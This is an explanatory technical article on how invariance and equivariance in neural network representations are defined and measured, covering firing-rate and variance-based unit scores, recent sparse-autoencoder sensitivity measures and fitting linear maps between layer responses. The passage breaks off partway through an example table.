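# Invariance and equivariance in learned neural representations, and how each is measured

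## How does invariance differ from equivariance?

A function is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same, and equivariant if its output changes with the input by a rule that is the same for every input. For example, when a pencil on a table rotates by 90 degrees, its length stays the same, so length is invariant under rotation. The direction of its tip also turns by 90 degrees, so direction is equivariant.

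Both ideas come from mathematics and are used to study artificial neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers (the weights) set by training on examples. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) illustrate invariance with a network that classifies photographs as dog or cat, which should give the same answer for a photograph and its mirror image. They illustrate equivariance with a network that draws boxes around objects, which should turn the boxes when the photograph turns. These requirements apply only to the output, so anyone who wants to explain the stages inside a trained network has to measure how those stages respond to such changes.

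### Units, channels and representations

A network computes its output in layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced, usually by taking weighted sums and applying a simple function to each. The most common such function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A unit is one of the resulting numbers, and its value varies with the input.

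Most image networks contain convolutional layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, and applies every filter at every position of the image. One filter's responses at all positions form a map called a channel. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, count each response as a unit, so a layer with H rows of positions, W columns and C filters has H × W × C units. A layer with 28 rows, 28 columns and 64 filters has 50,176 units in 64 channels.

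The representation of an input x is the vector of all responses of a layer to x. The notation for it is f(x).

### Transformations, groups and actions

A transformation g is a specified change to the input, such as rotating an image by 90 degrees, and gx is the input x after that change. Transformations often form a group, which is a set where any two transformations in succession amount to another in the set, one transformation changes nothing, and each has a partner that undoes it. The formal definition also requires that the bracketing of a chain of transformations makes no difference. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group, and rotating by 90 and then 270 degrees amounts to rotating by 0. *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) gives shifts of an image by whole pixels as a simple example, since two shifts add up to a shift and the opposite shift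 undoes each one.

The same group can change different kinds of objects. For example, a 90-degree rotation can move the pixels of an image or rearrange a list of four numbers. An action is a rule that assigns each member of the group a change on some set of objects. The identity member must leave every object unchanged, and applying h and then g must have the same effect as applying their combination gh. Equivariance relates two actions of the same group, one on the inputs and one on the responses.

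The orbit of an input is the set of all its transformed versions. A photograph of a face has four versions under the four rotations, while a plain disc at the centre of the image has only one.

Many interesting transformations do not form a group. Blurring an image, for example, has no inverse, because it loses detail that no later step can restore. The definitions of invariance and equivariance still apply to a single such transformation, and Quiroga and colleagues work with any finite set of transformations, whether or not it is a group.

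### The definitions

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, define equivariance in a form that lends itself to measurement. A representation f is equivariant to g if there is a map M_g on responses such that

f(gx) = M_g f(x) for every input x.

The left side is the response to the transformed input, and the right side is the response to the original input after the feature-space map M_g has been applied to it. M_g may differ from one transformation to the next, but it must be the same for all inputs. Otherwise every representation would count as equivariant, since for any single input some map turns one response into the other. Lenc and Vedaldi write "approximately equal" in place of the equals sign because trained networks seldom satisfy the equation exactly.

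Invariance is the case in which M_g is the identity, the map that changes nothing:

f(gx) = f(x) for every input x.

Strictly, then, every invariant representation is also equivariant, but when researchers contrast the two words, they use "equivariance" for the case where M_g changes something. Quiroga and colleagues also distinguish same-equivariance, where the response undergoes the same transformation as the input, as when rotating the image rotates a channel. General equivariance also allows the response to transform differently from the input. In their example, rotating the image shifts the response sideways.

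The feature-space maps of an equivariant representation combine in the same way as the transformations. Applying the definition twice gives f(ghx) = M_g f(hx) = M_g M_h f(x), so the map for the combination gh is M_h followed by M_g. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) states this property for the responses that a network can produce; the definition does not constrain M_g on other vectors. The property can be used to check any proposed map. For example, if g is a quarter turn, four turns restore the image, so applying M_g four times must restore the response.

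### An example with four curve detectors

Suppose four units respond to the same image patch, and each responds most strongly to a curve at a different orientation (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The table lists their responses to one curve at each of these orientations, with the sum and maximum of each row.

| Orientation of the curve | 0° unit | 90° unit | 180° unit | 270° unit | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
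| 0° | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 90° | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 180° | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 270° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Rotating the curve by 90 degrees moves every response one place to the right, and the last response goes to the front, so M_g turns (a, b, c, d) into (d, a, b, c). The same shift works for every row, so the family of four is equivariant. Four shifts bring back the original vector.

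Its sum and its maximum are invariant because neither depends on the order of the numbers. More generally, adding up any function over all transformed versions of an input gives an invariant total, because transforming the input only reorders the terms. *An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (2026) includes this among the basic properties of finite groups. The column of the 0° unit holds the same four numbers as each row, so adding the four units' responses to one curve gives the same total as adding one unit's responses over the whole orbit.

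A single unit from the family is neither invariant nor equivariant. The 0° unit is not invariant because its response drops from 1.0 to 0.2 when the curve turns from 0 to 90 degrees. It also fails to be equivariant. It responds with 0.2 to the curve at both 90 and 270 degrees, but if both curves rotate by a further 90 degrees, the responses become 0.0 and 1.0 respectively. M_g would have to map 0.2 to both 0.0 and 1.0, which no map can do.

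The four responses together also show the curve's orientation, which is given by the position of the largest response, while their maximum shows only that there is a curve. Cohen and Welling argue that losing the orientation in the middle of a network is harmful, because later layers cannot detect whether the parts of an object are arranged correctly if the responses to those parts are invariant. They tested the idea on randomly rotated handwritten digits. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 5.03% of the test digits. A network that computed responses at four rotations and took their maximum after every layer misclassified 3.21%, and one that kept the four responses separate until after the last convolutional layer misclassified 2.28%. The comparison covers one dataset of simple images, though the gap is large for a change of this size.

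The numbers in the table are idealised. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a family of ten rotated curve detectors in a trained image network for which the shift holds approximately.

### Responses that change without a rule

A whole representation can have the same problem as the 0° unit. If two inputs give the same response but their transformed versions give different responses, no M_g exists, because it would have to map one response to two different ones.

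Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, consider a transformation that swaps two input numbers and a unit that responds with the first number only. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 5) both give the response 1. After the swap they become (0, 1) and (5, 1), which give the responses 0 and 5, so the response before the swap doesn't determine the response after it. Adding a second unit that responds with the second number solves this problem, because swapping the input numbers then swaps the two responses.

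Shakerinava, Mondal and Ravanbakhsh (2022) prove the converse in *Transformation Coding*. If inputs with equal responses always have equal responses after the transformation, a suitable M_g exists. They construct it by taking a response, picking any input that produces it, transforming that input and computing the new response. The condition guarantees that every choice of input gives the same new response.

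### Two trivial cases

Read literally, the definitions admit representations that nobody would want to count, and any useful measure has to exclude them.

A unit that responds with 0.7 to every image is perfectly invariant to rotation and every other transformation, but it is useless because it can't distinguish one image from another. *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* (2020) makes this point about units whose activity is constant across all images, and adds that a unit that is inactive for both an image and its transformed copy also counts as invariant on that pair. The second case is more troublesome in practice, because a detector for something rare is inactive on nearly every pair. Constant units do occur in trained networks. Bökman and Kahl mention "dead" units, whose output after ReLU is always zero. A whole representation can also become constant, and *Sensorimotor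 World Models* names such collapse as a solution that equivariance alone fails to rule out.

A unit's invariance to rotation is meaningful only if the unit is also selective, responding to some inputs and not to most others. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) builds this requirement into its score for single units. For whole representations, Kvinge and colleagues divide the distance between responses to an image and its transformed copy by the typical distance between responses to different images. An average distance of 0.1 between responses to an image and its rotated copy indicates strong invariance if responses to different images are 10 apart, but no useful invariance if they are also 0.1 apart. This correction matters because Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can score as more invariant than trained ones.

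The other trivial case concerns equivariance. A representation is invertible if one can recover the input exactly from the response. Every invertible representation is equivariant to every reversible transformation, because M_g can recover the input from the response, transform it, and compute the response to the result. In symbols, M_g = f ∘ g ∘ f⁻¹, where f⁻¹ is the recovery step. Lenc and Vedaldi point this out, as do Shakerinava and colleagues. Quiroga and colleagues add that convolutional networks are approximately invertible, so some approximate M_g very likely exists for any of them. Calling a layer equivariant is therefore almost uninformative unless M_g is restricted.

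The map must therefore be simple as well. Lenc and Vedaldi suggest linear maps, in which each new response is a weighted sum of old ones, because the next stage of a network, or a classifier on top of the layer, also works with weighted sums. A map that amounts to reconstructing the image and running the network again would not help the later layers.

Requiring the map to be linear excludes some representations for which a map exists. Suppose we keep only the 0° and 90° units of the four curve detectors. Their responses to the four curves are (1.0, 0.2), (0.2, 1.0), (0.0, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.0). All four pairs differ, so a lookup table can map each pair to the next, but no linear map can. A linear map that is correct for the first and third pairs must swap the two responses. Swapping the second pair gives (1.0, 0.2), but the rotated curve gives (0.0, 0.2). Adding a constant to the weighted sums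 does not help. With all four units, the cyclic shift is a linear map that works.

A simple M_g shows that the effect of the transformation is easy to compute from the responses, but not that training produced this property. The raw pixels of an image are equivariant to a quarter turn by a very simple map, which moves each pixel value to its new place, and no learning is involved. Lenc and Vedaldi give a similar example of a hand-designed representation, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records the directions of edges in small cells of an image. Mirroring the image permutes the HOG entries exactly. Because simplicity is a matter of degree, a claim of equivariance should specify the class of maps it allows. Anyone who estimates M_g by fitting it to data has to choose this class.

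### Why equivariance usually belongs to sets of units

The composition rule explains why single units rarely have non-trivial equivariance. Suppose g is a quarter turn and M_g multiplies one unit's response by a real number m. Four quarter turns restore the image, so if the unit ever responds, m⁴ = 1 and m must be 1 or −1. If m is 1, the unit is invariant. If m is −1, the response changes sign with every turn, which is impossible after a ReLU because its outputs are never negative.

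There are exceptions. Before ReLU, a unit that subtracts the brightness of the left half of a patch from that of the right half changes sign when the patch is mirrored left to right, which is equivariance with m = −1. Doubling all pixel values doubles any weighted sum of them, and ReLU preserves this doubling, so a first-layer unit without an added constant is also equivariant to contrast on its own. The argument about quarter turns does not apply to contrast because repeated doubling never returns the original image. For rotations and reflections, the information about what changed generally has to be encoded in the pattern across several units.

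ReLU also limits what that pattern can look like. If two responses are 3 and −2 before ReLU, swapping them and then applying ReLU gives (0, 3), as does applying ReLU first and then swapping. But the order matters for a map that replaces the first response with the sum of both. Summing before ReLU gives a first response of 1, while summing after ReLU gives 3. Bökman and Kahl use a lemma showing that if applying one invertible linear map before ReLU has the same effect as applying another after it, both maps must be the same permutation of units, up to multiplication by positive numbers. *A Characterization Theorem for Equivariant Networks with Point-wise Activations* (2024) reaches a similar result for a wide class of functions that act on each unit separately. For odd functions, whose value at −a is minus their value at a, the permutations can also include changes of sign.

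So in a ReLU network where every layer is equivariant in this linear sense, a transformation either keeps a unit's response at that unit or moves it to another, possibly rescaling it. The shift in the curve-detector family is a permutation of this kind. This argument does not guarantee that the layers of a trained network are equivariant.

### Unit, channel or pooled output

Convolutional layers give the clearest case in which the answer depends on what one looks at. Such a layer uses the same filter weights at every position, an arrangement known as weight sharing, and equivariance to translation follows from it in a few lines. Write x(q) for the pixel at position q and w for the filter. The response at position p is

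r(p) = Σ_q x(q) w(q − p),

a sum over all positions q in which the weight depends only on the displacement from p. Shift the image by t, so that the pixel at q is now x(q − t). The new response at p is Σ_q x(q − t) w(q − p). Renaming the positions turns this into Σ_q x(q) w(q − (p − t)), which is r(p − t), the old response from t places back. Cohen and Welling give this derivation and show that a function such as ReLU, which treats all positions alike, preserves the property.

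In a numerical example, the image is a single row of six pixels, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, and the filter adds each pixel to twice its right-hand neighbour, so the channel has five units. The row then shifts one pixel to the right.

| Part of the layer | Original row | Shifted row | Behaviour under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit at the second position | 6 | 0 | Changes without a rule |
| Whole channel | 0, 6, 5, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 5, 1 | Equivariant: moves one place |
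| Maximum of the channel | 6 | 6 | Invariant |
| Every second unit of the channel | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 6, 1 | Changes without a rule |

For the single unit, the row 0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 also gives 6 at the second position, but after the shift it gives 12 where the first row gave 0. The maximum is an example of pooling, which replaces several responses with one summary number.

Many real networks keep only every second position to save computation, as in the last line of the table. At those positions, both the original row and the row 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0 give 0, 5, 0. After a shift of one pixel, the original row gives 0, 6, 1, but the other row gives 0, 10, 0. No M_g exists for this shift, because it would have to map the same response to two different ones. An M_g does exist for a shift of two pixels, which moves the original row's response by one place, from 0, 5, 0 to 0, 0, 5. Cohen and Welling state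 that, in general, a layer that keeps every second position remains equivariant only to shifts by multiples of two.

The edges of the image also break exact equivariance, because the derivation assumed that positions continue indefinitely. If the original row is shifted by two pixels, the channel becomes 0, 0, 0, 6, 5. The response of 1 is lost off the end, so the channel's sum drops from 12 to 11. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks* (2024) accordingly describes ordinary convolutional networks as only approximately equivariant to translation.

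Weight sharing does not guarantee equivariance to rotation. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter rotated the opposite way and then rotating the map. A channel with a single fixed filter is therefore not equivariant in general. If the layer also has the rotated copies of that filter, the stack of channels is equivariant, although no single channel is. M_g then rotates every map and permutes the channels. The centre of rotation does not move, so M_g only permutes the channels there, which is the cyclic shift of the four curve detectors.

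Taking the maximum over the four channels at each position produces a single map, whose features Cohen and Welling describe as rotation-invariant. Strictly, only the unit at the centre of that map is invariant. The map as a whole is equivariant because it rotates with the image. Getting a number that no quarter turn changes requires a second maximum, over all positions.

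## How is the invariance of a single unit scored?

An invariance score for a single unit must measure how little the unit's response changes under transformation, and it must be low for a unit that responds the same way to every input. Goodfellow and colleagues meet both requirements by counting how often a unit still responds after a transformation. Quiroga and colleagues compare the response's variation across transformations with its variation across inputs.

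### The firing-rate score

Goodfellow and colleagues treat a unit as a detector that fires when its response exceeds a threshold. They set each unit's threshold so that the unit fires on 1% of randomly drawn inputs. This fraction, called the global firing rate G, is therefore 0.01 for every unit, whatever the scale of its responses.

The next step is to find a set Z of inputs that drive the unit near its maximum and to transform each of them by limited amounts, for example by all rotations of less than 15 degrees. For each input in Z, one records the share of its transformed versions on which the unit fires. The local firing rate L is the average of these shares over Z, and the invariance score is

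S = L / G.

Suppose Z contains 10 video patches, and the transformed versions of each patch are the same patch in the current frame, the five frames before it and the five after it. That makes 110 patches. If the unit fires on 40 of them, L = 40/110 = 0.364 and S = 0.364/0.01 = 36.4, so the unit fires about 36 times as often on versions of its preferred patterns as on random patches. A unit that fires on every transformed version scores 100, the highest possible score at G = 0.01. A unit that fires no more often on these versions than on random patches scores 1.

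An always-active unit also scores 1. If its response is the same for every input, it fires on either all inputs or none, so no threshold makes it fire on exactly 1% of them. Goodfellow and colleagues let G exceed 0.01 in such cases. Here G and L are both 1, so S = 1. Dividing by G makes the score depend on selectivity.

Some units signal a pattern with a low response. In most of the 2009 tests, units produce values between −1 and 1, and a unit might give 0.8 for most patches and −0.9 for a vertical edge. The test therefore multiplies the response by 1 or −1 before applying the threshold, and keeps whichever sign gives the higher score. Taking the better of two results raises scores a little even for units with no real invariance. For networks whose training keeps average activity low, the sign is always 1.

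### Averaging over units

Goodfellow and colleagues score a whole network by averaging S over only the top-scoring units of its deepest layer, usually the top 20%. A good representation may use different units for an object's identity, orientation and position. The outputs of units that encode orientation have to change when the object rotates, so averaging over all units would lower the score of a network that has them.

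The choice of which units to average can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose one network has two units that score 60 and eight that score 5, while another has ten units that all score 20. The second network has the higher average over all units (20 versus 16), but the first has the higher average over the top fifth (60 versus 20).

Quiroga and colleagues object that the 2009 paper gives no method for choosing the proportion and no evidence that different groups of units specialise in this way. They add that different transformations may need different proportions. The average over the highest-scoring units is also too high unless the units are selected on one set of inputs and scored on another, because the highest of many noisy scores are high partly by luck.

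### Gratings and natural video

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the score to stacked autoencoders and convolutional deep belief networks, which are now mainly of historical interest. Both learn without labels. A stacked autoencoder is a series of layers, each trained so that its input can be reconstructed from its responses. A convolutional deep belief network shares filter weights across positions and pools neighbouring responses.

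Their first test used gratings, which are striped images whose brightness follows a sine wave:

I(x, y) = b + a sin(ω(x cos θ + y sin θ − φ)).

Here ω sets the spacing of the stripes, θ their orientation and φ their position, while b and a set the brightness and contrast. The test finds the grating that activates a unit most strongly, then varies φ alone to measure invariance to translation, or θ alone to measure invariance to rotation. Gratings allow exact control, but only over these few properties.

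The second test used natural video, filmed at 60 frames per second. The random inputs were patches from the videos, and the transformed versions of each patch came from the same position up to five frames earlier or later. To measure invariance to a particular change, the researchers used videos that showed it. They could therefore test rotation in depth, where an object turns to show another side, without writing a program to compute the turned image.

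The grating and video tests agreed well for translation. Across 378 single-layer autoencoders, networks that scored high on grating position also tended to score high on videos of translation. The tests agreed less well for rotation in the image plane. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to rotating the camera by hand, which introduced small amounts of other movement. The video scores for rotation and translation showed no clear relation to each other, which counts against another explanation they considered, that rotation far from the image centre looks like translation. The range of rotation may also be a cause, since the grating test turned the stripes through every orientation, while eleven video frames span only a sixth of a second of camera movement.

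Regularisation, meaning extra terms in training that favour small weights or low average activity, strongly affected the score. A single-layer autoencoder without it scored 25.88, and the best regularised one scored 32.41, both averaged over all units. At G = 0.01, these scores mean that the average unit fired on about 32% of the transformed patches with the best regularisation and 26% without it. The highest-scoring networks had learned edge detectors.

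Depth mattered less. The researchers retrained the best autoencoder of each depth 100 times, and the gain from one layer to three was clearly statistically significant but less than five points. Deeper autoencoders lost a little invariance to translation and gained more invariance to both kinds of rotation. In the abstract in the conference record, Goodfellow and colleagues say that autoencoders become invariant to increasingly complex transformations with depth, but they don't mention how small the gain was.

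The convolutional deep belief network improved much more between its two layers:

| Test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grating position | 68.7 | 95.3 |
| Grating orientation | 52.3 | 77.8 |
| Translation in video | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| Rotation in depth in video | 10.7 | 19.3 |

Part of this gain comes from the design. Pooling makes units tolerant of small shifts and enlarges the region of the image that affects each unit, from 11 × 11 pixels in layer 1 to 31 × 31 in layer 2. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that differences in the size of this region rule out a direct comparison with the autoencoders. The same caution applies to comparing the two layers, because a given shift is smaller relative to the larger region.

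*Locally Scale-Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014) later applied the score to convolutional networks, using images resized to between 0.3 and 1.2 times their original size, and again averaged the scores of the top 20% of units.

### Comparing variance across transformations and inputs

Quiroga and colleagues use no thresholds. They arrange one unit's responses in a matrix with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each of m transformations, one of which leaves the input unchanged. The entry a(i, j) is the response to input i after transformation j.

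The variance of a list of numbers is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, divided by one less than their count. Three quantities follow:

Transformation variance: TV = the mean over all inputs i of the variance of row i.

Sample variance: SV = the mean over all transformations j of the variance of column j.

Normalised variance: NV = TV / SV.

A low NV indicates invariance, whereas a high S does. Here is a unit's response to three inputs at three rotations:

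| Input | 0° | 90° | 180° | Variance of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 8 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Second image | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Third image | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Variance of the column | 9 | 9 | 9 | |

TV is 1 and SV is 9, so NV = 1/9, or about 0.11. Rotating the image changes this unit's response far less than switching to a different image does. If we swapped the table's rows and columns, NV would be 9, and the unit's response would depend mostly on rotation.

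The division is necessary because multiplying all of a unit's responses by a constant multiplies TV by the square of that constant, but leaves NV unchanged. Quiroga and colleagues found much larger variances in fully connected layers, whose units take input from every unit of the previous layer, than in convolutional ones. On TV alone, the fully connected layers would look less invariant only because their responses are larger.

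If a unit is constant over the whole matrix, TV and SV are both 0 and NV is undefined, so Quiroga and colleagues set it to 1 by convention. If SV is 0 but TV is not, they set NV to infinity. This can happen at the edge of a channel when every original image has a black border and a shift moves part of the object there.

The score for a convolutional channel is its average TV over all positions divided by its average SV over all positions. Averaging the ratios from each position instead would let a few positions with a tiny SV dominate. Both methods compare responses at fixed positions, so a channel whose map moves with the image can score as strongly variant even though it is equivariant and its maximum may be invariant.

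A variant of NV replaces variance with the average distance between pairs of responses. It suits units whose responses cluster around several values and also works with distances between entire channel maps. With squared distances, it gives essentially the same ratio as NV.

Quiroga and colleagues also tried analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have the same mean, with each transformation as a group. It classed almost every unit as variant because it detects very small differences. It can also miss variance. When the 0° curve detector from the earlier example is tested on curves at all four orientations, every rotation gives the same four responses in a different order. The group means are equal, so the test finds no effect, although the unit's response to each curve changes.

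### Stability and sensitivity to training

Quiroga and colleagues studied NV mainly in a small convolutional network trained on either MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). They used sets of 25 rotations, 25 rescalings and 25 shifts.

One check that NV responds to invariance was to train networks with increasingly strong data augmentation (adding transformed copies of the images to the training data), then measure every network on the strongest set of transformations. NV fell as augmentation increased, mostly in the fully connected layers near the output. This decrease is expected, since networks trained with augmentation also classify transformed images much better.

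They then trained 30 copies of the network from different random starting weights. The average NV of each layer was nearly the same in all 30, but the pattern across layers changed with the dataset and the kind of transformation. Thirty untrained networks also resembled one another. These results concern the distribution of scores within a layer and do not imply that a given unit has the same score in each copy, because units in separately trained networks have no fixed correspondence.

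The pattern across layers settled within the first one or two passes through the training data. The measure also needs few inputs and transformations. NV computed from 24 of each differed by at most 10.6% from its value with 2,304 of each, and with 385 of each the difference was at most 1.5%.

In the same experiments, the firing-rate score did not rise with augmentation and often fell. Quiroga and colleagues conclude that it is a poor indicator of invariance, but they tested a modified version of the score. Finding the exact 1% threshold requires storing a unit's response to every input, so they estimated it from a normal distribution. Their printed formula puts 1% of the distribution below the threshold, so a unit would fire on about 99% of inputs; this may be a misprint. Their formula for L also averages over a general set of inputs, while the original uses only those that drive the unit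 near its maximum. If that set was the whole dataset, L and G would be similar for almost any unit and the ratio would stay near 1.

One of their observations suggests that the approximation introduces error. They report different firing-rate scores for convolutional layers and for the ELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, applied directly after them. ELU preserves the order of responses, so the same 1% of inputs exceed the exact threshold before and after it, and the original score would not change. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the 2009 score, though the computation needed for exact thresholds is a real drawback.

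### How the two measures differ in use

The firing-rate score registers a change only if the response crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 5 and a rotation lowers a response from 10 to 6, the unit still fires and L is unaffected, but a fall from 5.1 to 4.9 counts as a complete failure. NV registers both changes in proportion to their squared size. It also doesn't require choosing a sign for the unit, because variance is the same whether the unit signals a pattern with high or low values. The threshold is an advantage for someone who treats the unit as a detector and wants to know whether it still detects the pattern after the transformation.

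Rarely active units are hard to score, whether the threshold follows the 2009 rule or is fixed at zero. Suppose a ReLU unit is positive on 0.3% of inputs and zero on the rest. A threshold of zero or above gives G of at most 0.003, and any threshold below zero gives G = 1. The 2009 rule requires G to be at least 0.01, so the threshold must be below zero, and the unit scores 1, like a constant unit. If the threshold were instead kept at zero and the measured G used, a unit with L = 0.5 would have a score L/G of 0.5/0.003, or 167. A detector for something half as common would then score twice as much, even if it were equally robust.

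NV handles silence better because images that produce no response add nothing to either variance, so they do not make the unit look invariant. Suppose a unit responds with 10 to one image out of 100 and with 0 to the other 99. If the response stays at 10 when the image rotates, TV and NV are both 0. If it falls to 0, TV and SV are both 0.5 and NV is 1. However, the result depends on that single image. If the sample leaves it out, the unit appears dead and also receives an NV of 1. An NV of 1 can therefore mean either that the unit is dead or that it responds to few images and stops responding when they rotate.

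An NV near 1 can also mean that the dataset already contains the transformation. The 0° curve detector responds to the four orientations with 1.0, 0.2, 0.0 and 0.2. If the inputs are curves at all four orientations, each row and column of the matrix holds these same four numbers, so NV = 1. With the same unit and rotations, but with three curves at 0° whose contrasts scale the responses by 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 as inputs, SV is tiny and NV is about 59. Quiroga and colleagues point out that training can also produce a value near 1.

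The firing-rate score also depends on the stimuli, since the random inputs set the threshold and the near-maximal inputs set the starting points. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) shows how the stimuli can make a score misleading. It adapts the L/G ratio to networks that measure how similar two images are, dividing the average similarity of nearby video frames by that of all pairs. The researchers traced the score back to the pixels and found that part of it came from unexpected objects, such as a corner flag, that happened to be in neighbouring frames.

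The range of the transformation can change a score as much as the choice of unit. For example, a detector that fires within 20 degrees of its preferred orientation always fires over rotations of up to 15 degrees, so L = 1 and S = 100. Over a full circle in steps of one degree, the same detector fires at 41 of 360 angles, so L = 0.114 and S = 11.4. NV also depends on the range, since larger rotations usually increase TV. A published score is hard to interpret without the range and the inputs, and even a high score describes the unit only over the range and inputs tested.

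### Scores published in 2025 and 2026

Some recent measures, such as *SEIS* (2026), score whole layers, while several new ones score single units. Some of the single-unit measures search for the changes that a unit tolerates instead of fixing a list of transformations beforehand. An early example, *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), generates a batch of images that all activate one unit strongly, while pushing the images to differ from one another. The score is the smallest distance between any two images. A unit that responds to only one pattern yields near-identical images and so a low score.

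In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) started from an image that strongly activated a unit and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for images that differed from it as much as possible while preserving the unit's response. They tested 77 output units of an image classifier, each selective for one category. The resulting images differed from the starting image more than two typical photographs differ from each other, yet the units' responses fell by only 34% on average. Strong rotations, shifts and rescalings changed the pixels less but lowered the responses more. A unit can therefore score poorly on these standard transformations and still tolerate large changes of other kinds, such as in brightness and contrast.

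The method gives two numbers, the size of the image change and the loss of response, so comparing units requires holding one number fixed. A loss of 34% is far from strict invariance. The search can find only images that its generator can produce, so a failed search does not prove that a unit is intolerant.

Bashiri, Baroni and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Aligning Single-Neuron Invariance Manifolds in Visual Cortex*, learn a continuous family of images that all excite one neuron near its maximum. They work with a network that predicts the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of macaques. To compare two neurons, they shift, rotate, rescale or shear the first neuron's images until these excite the second as strongly as possible. The score is

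(response − response to a grey image) / (peak response − response to a grey image),

which is 0 for no effect and 1 for the second neuron's own peak. The score depends on the order of the pair. For example, some neurons respond to stripes only at an exact position, while others respond to the same stripes at any position. The images of a position-sensitive neuron fully excite a tolerant one, but most of the tolerant neuron's images fail to excite the position-sensitive one.

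*Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets, 2025) divides the variance of a unit's response among several simultaneous changes to the image, and applies the method to three image classifiers. For independent changes, it uses Sobol indices. The index of rotation, for example, is calculated by averaging the unit's response at each rotation setting, then dividing the variance of those averages by the total variance of the response.

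Suppose rotation r and brightness b each take the values −1 and 1, independently and equally often. A response of 3r + b has variance 9 + 1 = 10, so the index is 0.9 for rotation and 0.1 for brightness. A response of r × b has an index of 0 for both, because its average is zero at each value of r and of b, even though changing either one reverses its sign. The total index includes such interactions and equals 1 for both variables here, so only a total index of zero is evidence of invariance. When the changes are not independent, Kharyuk and colleagues use Shapley values, which average a variable's contribution over all the orders in which the variables can be added.

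Similar measures are applied to language models through sparse autoencoders, which express a layer's responses as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Each feature's activation is a single number, so unit-level scores apply to it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collect 15 passages that activate a feature and have a language model write 10 similar ones. The feature's score is the share of the new passages that activate it. This score corresponds closely to L, with similar text in place of a defined transformation. It is not divided by anything like G, so a feature that is always active would score a perfect 1.

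The activating passages of 1,347 features had a clear common theme, according to an automated test. Of these features, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Because the new passages could have been poor imitations, human judges compared passages that activated a feature with 62 new ones that had failed to. They rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Rare features remain largely untested because the method excludes any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

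Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, score how consistently a feature fails to be invariant. They rewrite a prompt in several ways and record the change in each feature's activation. From the features with large changes, they keep those that change by more than a threshold in at least 80% of the observations, with at least 80% of these changes in the same direction. With five observations and a threshold of 0.5, a feature with changes of 3, 2, 4, −0.1 and 3 qualifies because four changes exceed the threshold and all four are increases. A feature with changes of 3, −2, 4, −3 and 3 does not qualify because only three of the five changes are in the same direction.

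Across 27 sparse autoencoders from eight language models, adding context or formatting around a request produced larger recurring changes in feature activation than small edits to wording or punctuation. On rewritten prompts not used for selection, the selected features changed in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for features drawn at random from those with large changes. The 2009 score applies a threshold to the response itself. Mei and Ma apply it to the change in activation, so they can also detect a feature that stays active but at a different level.

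## How is equivariance measured by fitting a map between responses?

A curve detector's response drops when the curve rotates, so the unit looks variant on its own, even if it belongs to a family of units whose responses shift together by an exact rule. To find such a rule, we test whether one map M_g predicts the whole representation's responses to transformed images from its responses to the originals. M_g is not known in advance for most layers of a trained network, so Lenc and Vedaldi estimate it from examples. They record a layer's responses to a set of images and to transformed copies, fit a map to these pairs, and measure its error on other images.

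Their map is affine, which means linear plus a constant:

f(gx) ≈ A_g f(x) + b_g.

If the layer has d responses, A_g is a d × d matrix and b_g is a list of d constants. Each row of A_g holds the weights that predict one response to the transformed image. A permutation of units is the special case in which every row contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

For the four curve detectors, this procedure recovers the rule exactly. Without b_g, each row of A_g has four unknown weights, and the four curves give four equations. The only solution is the cyclic shift. Real layers have thousands of responses, and the number of coefficients in A_g grows with the square of the number of responses.

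### Why a full matrix overfits

Lenc and Vedaldi first tested the method on HOG, a hand-designed representation that records edge directions in small cells of an image. They predicted a block of 5 × 5 cells from a surrounding 9 × 9 array, which gave the rotated image some margin at the edges. Even this small problem has about a million coefficients. Because each predicted response depends on some 2,500 inputs and there were only 1,000 training images, many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly.

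As a smaller example of the problem, suppose a layer has three responses and the true rule is that the first response after the transformation equals the second response before it. Two training images have responses (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so the correct predictions are 2 and 1. A new image has responses (3, 1, 2), so the correct prediction is 1.

| Weights on the three responses | First training image (correct: 2) | Second training image (correct: 1) | New image (correct: 1) |
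|---|---|---|---|
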